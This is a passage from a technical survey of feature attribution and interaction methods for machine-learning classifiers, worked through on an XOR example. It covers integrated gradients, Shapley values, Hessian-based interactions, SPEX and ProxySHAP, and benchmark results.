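| (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

All three rows use the same classifier, input and method. Each row correctly describes a comparison with its own baseline, but a user who sees only one row could conclude that both features matter equally, that neither matters, or that only x1 does.

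Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a neutral output, such as a black image for an image classifier. In the running example this rules out the second and third rows, but every point on the two axes is neutral. For the raw score, the integral simplifies to

IG_1 = (x1 − x1′) · (x2 + x2′)/2,

which is the change in x1 times the average value of x2 on the path. From a neutral baseline (0, c), x1 gets (1 + c)/2 and x2 gets (1 − c)/2. With c = 1, x1 gets everything. With c = 3, it gets 2 and x2 gets −1, although raising x2 at (1, 1) would raise the score. By choosing c, one can split the score between the features in any proportion without leaving the set of neutral baselines.

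The baseline (0, 0) has the advantage of symmetry, and integrated gradients from it gives both features ½·tanh(β·x1·x2) at every input. But the straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) stays inside one quadrant, so the attributions at (1, 1) do not depend on what the classifier does in the other three. The function max(0, x1)·max(0, x2), which equals the product x1·x2 in that quadrant and is zero elsewhere, gets the same attributions at (1, 1) as the product, even though its x1 effect never reverses.

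Integrated gradients also needs a smooth output. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that 20 to 300 gradient evaluations are enough, but a steep tanh changes only on a tiny part of the path. Suppose β is 1,000 and we evaluate the gradient at 20 evenly spaced points between (−1, 1) and (1, 1). The estimate for x1 is practically 0 if none of the points lies on the boundary and 100 if one does, while the correct value is 2. We can detect this error by checking completeness, because the sum of the attributions differs visibly from the change in the output.

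### Shapley values

The straight line is one of many paths from (−1, −1) to (1, 1). If we change x1 first, the decision falls from 1 to −1, then rises back to 1 when x2 changes, so x1 is credited with −2 and x2 with +2. If x2 changes first, the credits swap. The *Shapley value*, which comes from the theory of sharing costs, averages each feature's credit over all such orders, and here it is zero for both features.

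For two features, the Shapley value of the first is

φ1 = ½·[v(1) − v(∅)] + ½·[v(1, 2) − v(2)].

Here v(S) is the output when only the features in S have their actual values. The other features can be set to a single baseline, or, as is common in SHAP, the output can be averaged over values drawn from data. Sarpong and Commey call this average the interventional value and distinguish it from the conditional value, which is the average over only the cases that match the features in S. The two are equal when the features are independent.

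Suppose x1 and x2 are independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and consider the input (1, 1). As in the earlier balanced XOR data, fixing one feature doesn't change the average output, which is 0 here. Fixing both gives 1, so the formula gives each feature ½·0 + ½·1 = ½.

The equal split depends on the data as well as on the rule. If the features are independent with means m1 and m2, the Shapley values at (1, 1) are ½(1 − m1)(1 + m2) for x1 and ½(1 − m2)(1 + m1) for x2. If x1 is balanced (m1 = 0) but x2 is +1 in only 10% of cases (m2 = −0.8), x1 gets 0.1 and x2 gets 0.9, because the unusual value of x2 accounts for most of the difference from the average output. If x2 is +1 in 90% of cases, the shares are reversed, even though XOR treats the features alike in both cases.

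### How the methods divide the interaction

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Distributing Synergy Functions*, describe attribution methods as rules for dividing interactions. They first split the output into the effect of each feature alone and the effects of groups of features beyond those of their members. For two features, the effect of the pair is

v(1, 2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅),

which is the mixed difference between the baseline and the input. With this split, the Shapley value of x1 becomes its own effect, v(1) − v(∅), plus half of the mixed difference.

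For the baseline (0, 0), neither feature has an effect alone and the mixed difference is 1, so each feature gets half. For (−1, −1), each feature alone has an effect of −2 and the mixed difference is 4. Half of 4 cancels the −2, so each feature gets 0. For (−1, 1), the mixed difference is 0 because x2 does not change. In the first two cases, the method must compute everything needed to find the interaction, but it then adds the interaction to the features' own effects.

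Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide an interaction differently. For x1ᵃ·x2ᵇ with the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives x1 the share a/(a + b). In x1²·x2, x1 therefore gets two-thirds, while Shapley values give it half. The methods agree on x1·x2 because its exponents are equal. Sundararajan and colleagues give another example, min(x1, x2) at the input (1, 3) with the baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to x1 because x1 is the smaller value all along the path, whereas Shapley values attribute half to each input. They consider a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

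Once a method has divided an interaction between the features, the user cannot tell it from ordinary effects, as with Fryer and colleagues' equal SHAP values for XOR. At (1, 1), both methods give ½ and ½ for the product x1x2 and also for the score (x1 + x2)/2, which has no interaction. This holds with the baseline (0, 0) or with balanced data. The attributions differ only at other inputs, such as (−1, −1), where the sum gets −½ and −½ while the product still gets ½ and ½.

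### What the attributions cannot tell a user

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit. It applies to every method that is complete and linear, which includes integrated gradients and SHAP. *Linear* here means that if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Suppose a user wants to distinguish two ways in which the output might respond to a feature near the input, such as rising and falling. The theorem makes two assumptions:

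- The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline, or some of the data used as a baseline, lies outside the neighbourhood of interest.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Under these assumptions, no test based only on the attributions is guaranteed to do better than guessing. Any such test has a lowest probability of answering correctly among models with the first behaviour, and another among models with the second. These two probabilities sum to at most 1, and a coin flip also achieves a sum of 1.

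The proof does not depend on interactions. If a model depends on only one feature, completeness and linearity fix that feature's attribution as the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Changing the model near the baseline but not near the input can therefore produce any attribution. For example, if a function of one feature has slope 1 around x = 1 and equals 1 at that point, then with a baseline at 0 the feature's attribution is 2 if the function equals −1 at the baseline and −2 if it equals 3 at the baseline.

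A positive attribution therefore does not mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero attribution does not mean that the feature has no effect. In the running example, the baseline (−1, −1) gives both features zero attribution, although reversing either one flips the decision. The baseline (0, 3) gives x2 an attribution of −1, although its slope is positive.

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient does detect whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. This is the reverse of the saturation example that motivated integrated gradients. The two results are compatible because Sundararajan and colleagues want to account for the difference from a baseline, while Bilodeau and colleagues want to predict the effect of a nearby change.

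The theorem's guarantee covers the worst case, so attributions could in principle be more reliable on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images no method clearly beat guessing.

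They propose deciding what one wants to know and then running the model on altered inputs. XOR on four corners needs only four runs. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change faster than its input, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a relevant response with over 90% probability and no false alarms.

### When do the numbers become informative?

The impossibility theorem depends on how many models the user considers possible. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) studies this dependence. It starts with all the models in a class that give the observed prediction and keeps only those that would also get the same explanation. The explanation is *informative* if the remaining models can label other inputs in fewer ways than the full set could. By this definition, gradients are uninformative for the class of all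 differentiable functions but informative if the gradient and the curvature are known to be small. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones.

Any function on the four corners has the form w0 + w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w12·x1·x2. With balanced data, this definition gives Shapley values of w1 + w12/2 and w2 + w12/2 at (1, 1). If the output there is 1 and both Shapley values are ½, then w0 must be 0, and the output is −w12 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and 2·w12 − 1 at (−1, −1).

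The two Shapley values of ½ rule out every classifier that treats (1, −1) and (−1, 1) differently, but w12, the strength of the interaction, can still have any value. If w12 is 1, the score is the product of the two features. If it is ¼, the score is positive only at (1, 1), as in AND. If it is −½, the score is negative only at (−1, −1), as in OR.

If the user also knows that the output is always exactly +1 or −1, the explanation identifies the XOR-like rule completely, because −w12 and 2·w12 − 1 must then each be +1 or −1, and the only solution is w12 = 1. This does not contradict Bilodeau and colleagues, whose theorem requires a feature that takes more than a few values. If the output were a real-valued score instead, the same numbers would leave the interaction undetermined.

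### Giving up completeness

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) question the requirements behind such results in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*. They keep linearity, in the stronger form that the attribution of a weighted sum of any two models is the weighted sum of their attributions. They reject completeness and the rule that a feature without influence must get zero, because together with linearity these restrict the attribution too much. For a smooth model, the three requirements force the attribution to equal the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method is also stable under small changes to the model, Taimeskhanov and Garreau can bound the remainder by the model's largest curvature.

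For the product at (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), the gradient term is (1, 1), which sums to 2, and the remainder is (−½, −½). The remainder is half as large as the gradient term, so the attributions here are not close to the gradient times the input. The remainder is the attribution of the tangent's error, (x1 − 1)(x2 − 1), which is a pure product.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau instead begin with the simplest models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside. The user decides what attribution each feature should get for every such box. A continuous model is approximately a weighted sum of these box models, so its attributions are approximately the same weighted sum of theirs. In the limit, each attribution is a weighted average, or more generally an integral, of the model's outputs over the input space, and choosing a method means choosing the weights.

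Their two-feature example leads to the partial dependence of each feature, which is the average of its ICE curves. Partial dependence is not complete, so the impossibility theorem does not apply to it. But for a centred product, such as (x1 − ½)(x2 − ½) on the unit square, both attributions are zero at every input, so the explanation omits the interaction instead of dividing it between the features. Giving up completeness therefore does not by itself reveal the interaction.

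The framework also allows negative weights. With weights of +1 on two opposite corners of a rectangle and −1 on the other two, the integral is the mixed difference, which is 4 for XOR. The formula would assign this number to a single feature, although it describes both features together.

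## How can the interaction itself be measured?

The mixed difference describes two features together, so a method that reports it needs a number for every pair of features as well as for every single feature. For small changes, the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian provide the pairwise numbers. For the score x1·x2, the Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and ones off it at every input. The score is therefore linear in each feature when the other is fixed, and its slope along x1 rises by 1 when x2 rises by 1. The value, gradient and Hessian at any one point are enough to reproduce this score exactly everywhere, including at (−1, −1), where the tangent from (1, 1) was off by 4.

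### Second derivatives of the smoothed decision

The smoothed decision tanh(βg) has the gradient β·sech²(βg)·∇g. Both the multiplier and ∇g vary with the input, so differentiating again gives two terms:

∇²tanh(βg) = β·sech²(βg)·[∇²g − 2β·tanh(βg)·∇g∇gᵀ].

Here ∇²g is the Hessian of the score g, and the (i, j) entry of the matrix ∇g∇gᵀ is the product of g's slopes along features i and j.

At the origin of the running example, the score and its gradient are zero, so the Hessian of the output reduces to β·∇²g. Its eigenvectors are the two diagonals, (1, 1) with eigenvalue β and (1, −1) with eigenvalue −β. The output therefore curves upwards when both features move in the same direction and downwards when they move in opposite directions, which is why the second-derivative remedy of Baehrens and colleagues works there.

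At other points, the off-diagonal entry is β·sech²(u)·(1 − 2u·tanh(u)), where u = β·x1·x2. It is negative when |u| exceeds 0.77. With β = 10, it is 10 at (0, 1) but −2.2 at (0.1, 1), although the same entry for the score is 1 at both points. Raising x2 at (0.1, 1) makes the score steeper in x1, but it also moves the input farther from the boundary, into a flatter part of the tanh curve, and this flattening has the larger effect. The other smooth version of XOR, tanh(βx1)·tanh(βx2), has a positive off-diagonal entry everywhere. The sign of the entry at a given point can therefore depend on how one smooths the decision.

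### Interaction created by the output curve

The second term in the brackets can be nonzero even if the score has no interaction. For the additive score x1 + x2, ∇²g is zero, but the Hessian of the smoothed decision has the off-diagonal entry −2β²·sech²(βg)·tanh(βg). The table compares the two classifiers for β = 10.

| Input | x1·x2 | tanh(10·x1·x2) | x1 + x2 | tanh(10·(x1 + x2)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
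| (0, 0) | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.05, 0) | 1 | 10 | 0 | −73 |
| (0.1, 1) | 1 | −2.2 | 0 | −2×10⁻⁷ |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −2×10⁻⁶ | 0 | −3×10⁻¹⁵ |

For the additive score, the Hessian entry is zero on the boundary but reaches a size of 0.77β², or 77 here, close to it. For the product, the entry never exceeds 10. Ranking classifiers by their largest Hessian entries would therefore make the additive one appear to have the stronger interaction.

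This interaction is real for the smoothed output. When the output is already close to 1, raising one feature leaves less room for the other to raise it further. *BELIEF in Dependence* (2022) makes this point about generalised linear models, such as logistic regression. Such a model can impose interactions on the predicted probability even when its formula contains only main effects, because the curve that converts scores into probabilities varies in slope.

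Changing the output scale can also remove an interaction. For example, taking the logarithm of a product of positive features turns it into a sum of their logarithms. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) uses a family of output curves with a parameter λ, which gives the logarithm of the product at λ = 0 and the product itself at λ = 1. The interaction disappears at λ = 0 and grows stronger as λ approaches 1, while its pattern stays the same.

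No such change of scale can remove an XOR-like reversal. If T is an increasing function, the slope of T(g) with respect to x1 is the slope of g times a positive number, or zero where T is flat. So if the effect of x1 changes from positive to negative as x2 changes, T cannot make it positive everywhere. In a sum of one-feature functions, the effect of x1 does not depend on x2. One can therefore distinguish XOR from an interaction created by the output curve by checking whether the direction of a feature's effect reverses, not just how large the second derivative is.

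### Networks without curvature

Many neural networks are built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, z). The raw scores of these networks are piecewise linear, so their Hessian is zero almost everywhere. For example, the function |x1 − x2|, which matches XOR in the 0/1 coding, is the sum of two ReLU units, max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2 − x1). Its mixed difference over the four corners is −2, but its second derivatives are zero everywhere except on the line x1 = x2, where they are undefined.

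One can still compute a nonzero Hessian for the probability or the training loss of such a network, but that Hessian describes the output curve. Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, derived it exactly for the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. It is

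W·(diag(p) − p·pᵀ)·Wᵀ,

where p lists the class probabilities and W contains the gradients of the raw scores. With two classes, this simplifies to p1·p2·v·vᵀ, where v is the difference between the two gradients. Each off-diagonal entry is then a product of two first-order slopes and a factor common to all pairs, so it says nothing about interactions in the raw scores.

Singla and colleagues proved that the Hessian is again close to this simple form and adds little to the gradient when there are many classes and the prediction is confident. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, explanations with and without the Hessian were similar when the network was confident and differed when it was not. They conjecture that the Hessian makes explanations more faithful in the uncertain cases. Even in those cases, the curvature comes from the competition between classes in the softmax function.

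Measuring interactions in the raw scores requires smoothing the creases. A common method replaces each ReLU with SoftPlus, (1/k)·log(1 + exp(k·z)), which rounds off the corner and approaches ReLU as k grows. For |x1 − x2| at (1, 1), which lies on the crease, the off-diagonal entry of the Hessian becomes −k/2. This is −5 for k = 10 and −50 for k = 100, so its size can't be interpreted without knowing k.

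Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, smooth the network's output instead of its individual units. They define the interaction as the Hessian of the output averaged over Gaussian noise, the same smoothed function whose gradient SmoothGrad estimates. Averaging the Hessians of noisy copies would not work, because every one of them is zero. SmoothHess instead multiplies the noise by the gradient. If z1 is the noise on x1 and σ its width, the entry for x1 and x2 is the average of

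z1 · (slope of x2 at the noisy copy) / σ².

For |x1 − x2| at (1, 1), the slope of x2 is −1 when the noise puts x1 above x2 and +1 when it puts x1 below. A positive z1 therefore tends to occur with a negative slope, and the formula gives −0.56/σ. For x1·x2, it gives 1 for every σ.

Like SmoothGrad, SmoothHess gives 0 for the hard decision sign(x1·x2), because that output has jumps. Torop and colleagues mention related formulas that use outputs instead of gradients. One averages f·z1·z2/σ⁴, where f is the output at the noisy copy, and gives the hard decision an interaction of 0.23 at (1, 1) with σ = 1.

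One test of SmoothHess used a ReLU network trained to memorise a product K·x1·x2, where K was 5, 3, 12 or −10 depending on the quadrant. At the origin, SmoothHess gave values close to 2.5, the average of the four numbers, at all but very small noise widths. The SoftPlus method's value crossed 2.5 as k varied but did not stay there. SmoothHess thus weighted the quadrants equally, but the average hides the negative interaction in one of them. If K were 5 in two quadrants and −5 in the other two, the average would be zero.

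One test of SmoothHess on image classifiers measured how well a second-order approximation predicted the raw score around an image. For CIFAR-10 photographs and changes of length up to 0.25, the mean squared error was 0.30 with the plain gradient, 0.013 with SmoothGrad and 0.00098 with SmoothGrad and SmoothHess together. Smoothing the gradient gave most of the improvement in absolute terms, but adding the interactions reduced the remaining error about thirteenfold. The main limitation is the size of the interaction matrix, which has about 10¹⁰ entries for a typical ImageNet photograph.

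### Integrated Hessians

A single Hessian has the same problem with saturation as a single gradient. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, deal with it by applying integrated gradients twice. The attribution of x1 is itself a function of the input, so they compute how much x2 contributes to it. For two different features i and j, this gives

Γ_ij = (x_i − x_i′)(x_j − x_j′) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ s·t·∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j (x′ + s·t·(x − x′)) ds dt.

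The main effect of x_i is its attribution minus its interactions with the other features. Main effects and interactions sum to the change in output from the baseline. This sum counts each pair of features twice, as Γ_ij and as Γ_ji, which are equal.

For tanh(β·x1·x2) at (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each feature ½·tanh(β). Applying the method again halves this, so the interaction Γ_12 is ¼·tanh(β). When β is large, the pair gets a total of about ½ and each feature a main effect of about ¼, although the Hessian at (1, 1) is practically zero. The score (x1 + x2)/2 has nearly the same integrated gradients, but its pair gets 0, so the interaction value distinguishes the two classifiers.

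Janizek and colleagues demonstrate this with a neural network trained on XOR in the 0/1 coding. With the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives identical attributions to the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1). Integrated Hessians finds a negative interaction at (1, 1) and none at (0, 0). The network was saturated at all four data points, so the ordinary Hessian was zero at each of them. The formula x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 gives the following values for an idealised version of the network:

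| Input | Output | Integrated gradients: x1, x2 | Integrated Hessians: x1, x2, pair | Each feature alone, mixed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 1, 1, −2 |

At (1, 1), either feature alone would raise the output by 1, but together they cancel. Integrated Hessians gives the right signs but only half of the true interaction, because it assigns the other half to the main effects. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn criticise this and propose assigning the effects of single features and pairs directly, as in the last column, and using Integrated Hessians only to divide up interactions that involve three or more features.

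The output curve can distort this method's results too. For tanh(10·(x1 + x2)) at (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), the pair gets −1.41, almost three times the size of the product's ½. The mixed difference is −1, since either feature alone takes the output to almost 1. For the raw score x1 + x2, both measures are 0.

Janizek and colleagues also used interactions to compare two models on the sentence "this movie was not bad". A pre-trained language model, DistilBERT, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and the interaction between "not" and "bad" was positive. A smaller network trained from scratch classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, including the one between "movie" and "bad".

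### Averaging mixed differences over contexts

With more than two features, the mixed difference of a pair depends on the values of the others. Let T be the set of other features that have their actual values while the rest are at the baseline, and let v be the output. The mixed difference of i and j in this context is

v(T, i, j) − v(T, i) − v(T, j) + v(T).

The *Banzhaf interaction index* is its average over all sets T. The *Shapley interaction index* gives each size of T equal total weight. Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, extend the calculation to a set S of any size. For each T, they add the outputs for subsets of S that lack an even number of S's features and subtract the outputs for the other subsets, then average the results over all T. They prove that the Banzhaf index is the only measure that satisfies four conditions, one of which is that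 merging two features into one adds no influence. They also derive it by fitting a polynomial to the classifier, so it extends a linear surrogate to products of features.

With only two features there is a single context, and both indices equal the mixed difference. For XOR in the ±1 coding with the baseline (−1, −1) and the input (1, 1), changing either feature alone changes the output by −2, and the index is 4. The effect of x1 is therefore −2 when x2 is at the baseline and −2 + 4 = 2 when x2 has its actual value. A feature's effect reverses like this whenever the interaction has the opposite sign to the feature's individual effect and is larger in magnitude. For AND with the same outputs of −1 and 1, the individual effects are 0 and the interaction is 2, so neither effect reverses. A user needs both the individual effects and the interaction index to tell the two rules apart.

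Pairwise interactions can cancel when averaged over contexts, just as single-feature effects can. In the three-feature parity x1·x2·x3, with the baseline (−1, −1, −1) and the input (1, 1, 1), the mixed difference of x1 and x2 is −4 when x3 is −1 and 4 when x3 is 1. These values average to 0, and the same happens for the other two pairs, so both pairwise indices are 0 for all three pairs. The interaction appears only at order three, where the index is 8.

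Measuring higher-order interactions takes a lot of computation. Ten features form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500, since d features form d(d − 1)/2 pairs. A product of d features requires the term of order d, which takes 2^d outputs to compute, or 1,024 for ten features. In the speed tests of Janizek and colleagues, even a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index would have taken about 1,000 hours to explain 1,000 inputs with 500 features each. Integrated Hessians was slower than the alternatives when inputs had few features, but it scaled better because existing software can compute all entries of a Hessian in parallel.

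### Explaining groups of features

A complete list of interactions can also be too long to read. In *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024) examined a prediction of bicycle rentals from ten features. A method that assigns a value to every combination of features returned 751 nonzero values. Ordinary SHAP returned a short list, but it assigned winter a positive effect on predicted demand and a medium temperature a negative one.

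Their method, iSHAP, divides the features into groups and gives each group one number. It looks for the division that minimises

(f(x) − sum of v over the groups)² + λ · (number of pairs within groups),

where v is the output when only one group has its actual values, measured from the average output. The first term penalises separating features that interact, and the second penalises large groups. In the bicycle example, iSHAP grouped season, humidity and temperature, and also weekday and wind speed. The explanation became that it was a warm, dry day for winter, and a Saturday with little wind.

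For XOR with balanced data, each feature alone has the value 0 and both together have the value 1. Separating them leaves a squared error of 1, so iSHAP groups them if λ is below 1. It keeps them separate for the additive score (x1 + x2)/2. However, the value iSHAP gives a group is its total contribution, not a measure of how strongly its members interact. In the 2021 version of their paper, Janizek and colleagues show that the group attributions of Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu are Shapley values of groups, and they make the same distinction about them.

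To avoid trying every division, iSHAP first tests whether each pair of features has a nonzero average mixed difference, and only considers groups linked by pairs that do. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss interactions that average to zero. Parity is also difficult when the average is not exactly zero. With ten balanced features, a pair's mixed difference is zero in 255 of the 256 possible contexts, and a random sample of contexts may well miss the remaining one.

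### Searching for interactions in language-model inputs

In a text, the features can be words or sentences, each kept or masked. Even 100 features form more than 75 million sets of five, too many to test them all. Recent methods assume that only a few interactions matter and search for those.

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) writes the model's output as a weighted sum of parities. Each parity is +1 or −1 depending on whether the number of kept features in some set is even or odd. XOR of two features needs only one such term, while AND needs four. SPEX runs the model on masks chosen to reveal the sums of groups of unknown weights. If few weights are large, many groups contain only one large weight.

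SPEX then has to find which set of features that weight belongs to. Flipping a feature in every mask, from kept to masked or the reverse, changes the sign of the weight if the feature belongs to the set and leaves it unchanged otherwise. SPEX flips chosen groups of features at once and decodes the resulting signs with an error-correcting code. The number of flips grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. The experiments used a code suited to sets of up to about five features, so a parity of ten features would need a larger code.

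SPEX handled about 1,000 features, compared with about 20 for earlier interaction methods. It reconstructed the outputs of language models under random masks up to 20% more faithfully than methods that give one number per feature. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", such methods gave "never" and "fails" separate positive weights, while SPEX identified the double negative. In a question-answering example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary. As with LIME, the fidelity score applies to a particular neighbourhood, here mostly texts missing about half of their words or sentences.

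SPEX's search still needs about 20,000 runs of the model for 100 features, according to Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) in *ProxySPEX*. They noticed that when many features interact, smaller sets of those features usually interact too. They removed one feature at a time from each important set in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, and on average more than 80% of the resulting sets were also important. Boosted decision trees are good at learning such hierarchies, so ProxySPEX trains them to predict the model's outputs on masked inputs and reads the parity weights from the trees. It matched the fidelity of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs, and was roughly 15–25% more faithful than a linear surrogate.

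A pure XOR has no such hierarchy, so XGBoost's first split on balanced XOR brought no improvement. Butler and colleagues tested artificial functions made of ten random parities of five features each, with no smaller interactions, and confirmed that boosted trees do poorly on them. SPEX does not rely on a hierarchy, so it is the better choice for such rules despite the computation it needs.

The choice of mask also determines whether the problem arises. For x1·x2 at (1, 1), masking a feature with −1 leaves a pure XOR. Masking it with 0 produces an AND, which hides the reversal, as in LIME, but leaves single-feature effects that trees can find.

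*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which also imitates the model with boosted trees. It computes the trees' interaction indices exactly, and avoids the computation that grows exponentially with tree depth and slows ProxySPEX. It can then estimate how the trees differ from the model and correct the indices accordingly. On 54 datasets of tables, images, texts and graphs, its errors were often orders of magnitude lower than those of ProxySPEX and of KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method. It also worked with more than 1,000 features.

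The correction could in principle recover an XOR that the trees missed, but its random error grows quickly with the order of the interaction. For interactions of up to k features among n, Thies and colleagues recommend it only if n is below 30 or the number of model runs is much larger than n^(k−1). With 100 features and interactions of order three, the correction would need far more than 10,000 runs. Their artificial test functions consist of AND-like terms, which contain the smaller interactions that help trees, so the tests do not establish how well the method handles XOR. ProxySHAP can also use a linear surrogate with a separate term for each combination of features. This represents a two-feature XOR exactly, but the number of terms soon becomes impractical.

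Even a successful search leaves the user with many numbers. ProxySPEX needed about 200 parity weights to keep its fidelity on film reviews of 256 to 512 words. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that people find interactions harder to interpret than one weight per word.

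## How do the methods perform when the true rule is known?

For most trained classifiers, nobody knows the correct explanation of a prediction. Researchers therefore test explanation methods on rules they built themselves. They generate data from a rule, train a network until it follows the rule almost perfectly, and compare each explanation with a correct answer derived from the rule. The rule alone does not determine that answer, because researchers still have to turn a rule such as XOR into one number per feature, and they do so in different ways.

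### Random Boolean formulae

In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) generated ten random formulae of each size from 3 to 10 variables. The monotonic formulae contain only AND and OR, so changing a variable from false to true never makes the output false. The non-monotonic ones can also contain NOT and XOR. For each formula, they trained a network with 12 inputs to 100% accuracy, so the inputs that the formula doesn't use have no effect on the network's output. They then explained the output for every possible combination of input values.

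Their correct answer is the *degree of responsibility*, a measure from the theory of causation. A variable's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables one must change before changing this variable flips the output. Changing those other variables alone must not flip the output. In "false OR false", each variable has a responsibility of 1. In "true OR true", one must first make the other variable false, so each has ½. In XOR, changing any one variable always flips the output, so each has 1.

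The table shows the average distance between the explanations and the correct answer, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence compares how two lists distribute their total over the features and is 0 when they agree.

| Method | AND and OR, 3 variables | AND and OR, 10 variables | With NOT and XOR, 3 variables | With NOT and XOR, 10 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-ReX | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.021 | 0.072 |
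| Integrated gradients | 0.047 | 0.075 | 0.071 | 0.105 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.046 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.109 |
| Plain gradient | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.128 | 0.122 |
| Shapley values, sampled | 0.094 | 0.175 | 0.139 | 0.269 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.127 | 0.206 | 0.160 | 0.303 |
| Input times gradient | 0.499 | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.342 |

DeepLIFT compares the activity of each unit in the network with its activity for a reference input, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values with a weighted linear fit. B-ReX, the researchers' own method, comes first in every column, but they designed it to estimate responsibility, which is the quantity the test measures. It also masks variables by setting them to a third value, "unassigned". In the three-valued logic they use, XOR with one unassigned input is unassigned, which probably makes XOR easy for B-ReX.

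With ten variables, allowing NOT and XOR raises the error of the sampled Shapley values from 0.175 to 0.269 but slightly lowers that of the plain gradient. Armoni-Friedmann and colleagues point out that Shapley estimates are sensitive to how one samples because effects reverse in XOR. A fixed baseline may also contribute to the higher error. With 0/1 coding and the baseline (0, 0), both Shapley values for XOR are zero at (1, 1), although both variables have a responsibility of 1.

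The researchers also repeated an earlier test that counts a variable as relevant only if it is decisive. They object to this definition because neither variable is decisive in "true OR true", though they think both matter. The score is the share of inputs for which the highest-ranked variables are exactly the relevant ones. For XOR, B-ReX scored 1.00, DeepLIFT 0.83, sampled Shapley values 0.69 and the plain gradient 0.68. For two XORs joined by AND, the plain gradient scored highest at 0.77, ahead of DeepLIFT (0.73), B-ReX (0.64) and sampled Shapley values (0.54).

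### XOR in images

In an image, the features are pixels, and neighbouring pixels usually resemble each other, which creates a second source of error unrelated to XOR. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) generated 40,000 images of 64 by 64 pixels for each task. In the XOR task, every image contains a T-shaped and an L-shaped figure in fixed positions. Each figure is either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether the two figures match in this respect. The correct explanation consists of the pixels of both figures, which cover about an eighth of the image before blurring.

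The background is either independent noise for each pixel, blurred noise, or a photograph. Blurring makes background pixels resemble the noise underneath the figures. A network can then use a background pixel to subtract noise from a figure, even though that pixel alone contains no information about the class. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor variable*. A network that does this depends on the background, so an explanation that highlights the background may describe the network correctly. Such an explanation counts as wrong here because the researchers want explanations to highlight features that are related to the class.

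The networks classified at least 99.9% of the XOR images correctly. Clark and colleagues tested sixteen explanation methods and a Laplace filter, which detects edges in the image without using the network. On XOR images with blurred backgrounds, the filter scored better than nearly all the explanation methods, so a good score is possible without any information about the rule. An explanation that highlights both figures would also score the same if the classifier had added their brightness instead of applying XOR.

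In the XOR task, the figures had the same strength in independent and blurred noise, so comparing the two backgrounds gives an estimate of the effect of correlated pixels. Blurring made explanations worse in most cases. The effect of XOR itself is harder to isolate because the linear task differs in more than the rule. Each of its images contains only one figure, whose weight against independent noise was 0.03 instead of 0.1.

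Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, separate the two errors in a small example. The class is the sign of s1·s2, but the classifier sees only

x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d, x3 = d,

where d is noise. The classifier can remove the noise with the score (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3), which equals s1·s2. After smoothing with tanh, its gradient is a positive multiple of

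(s2, s1, s1 − s2).

The first two weights are the same as in the running example. The third weight is the error from the suppressor. It is zero when s1 = s2, but when s1 = 1 and s2 = −1 the weights are (−1, 1, 2), so the noise feature gets the largest weight.

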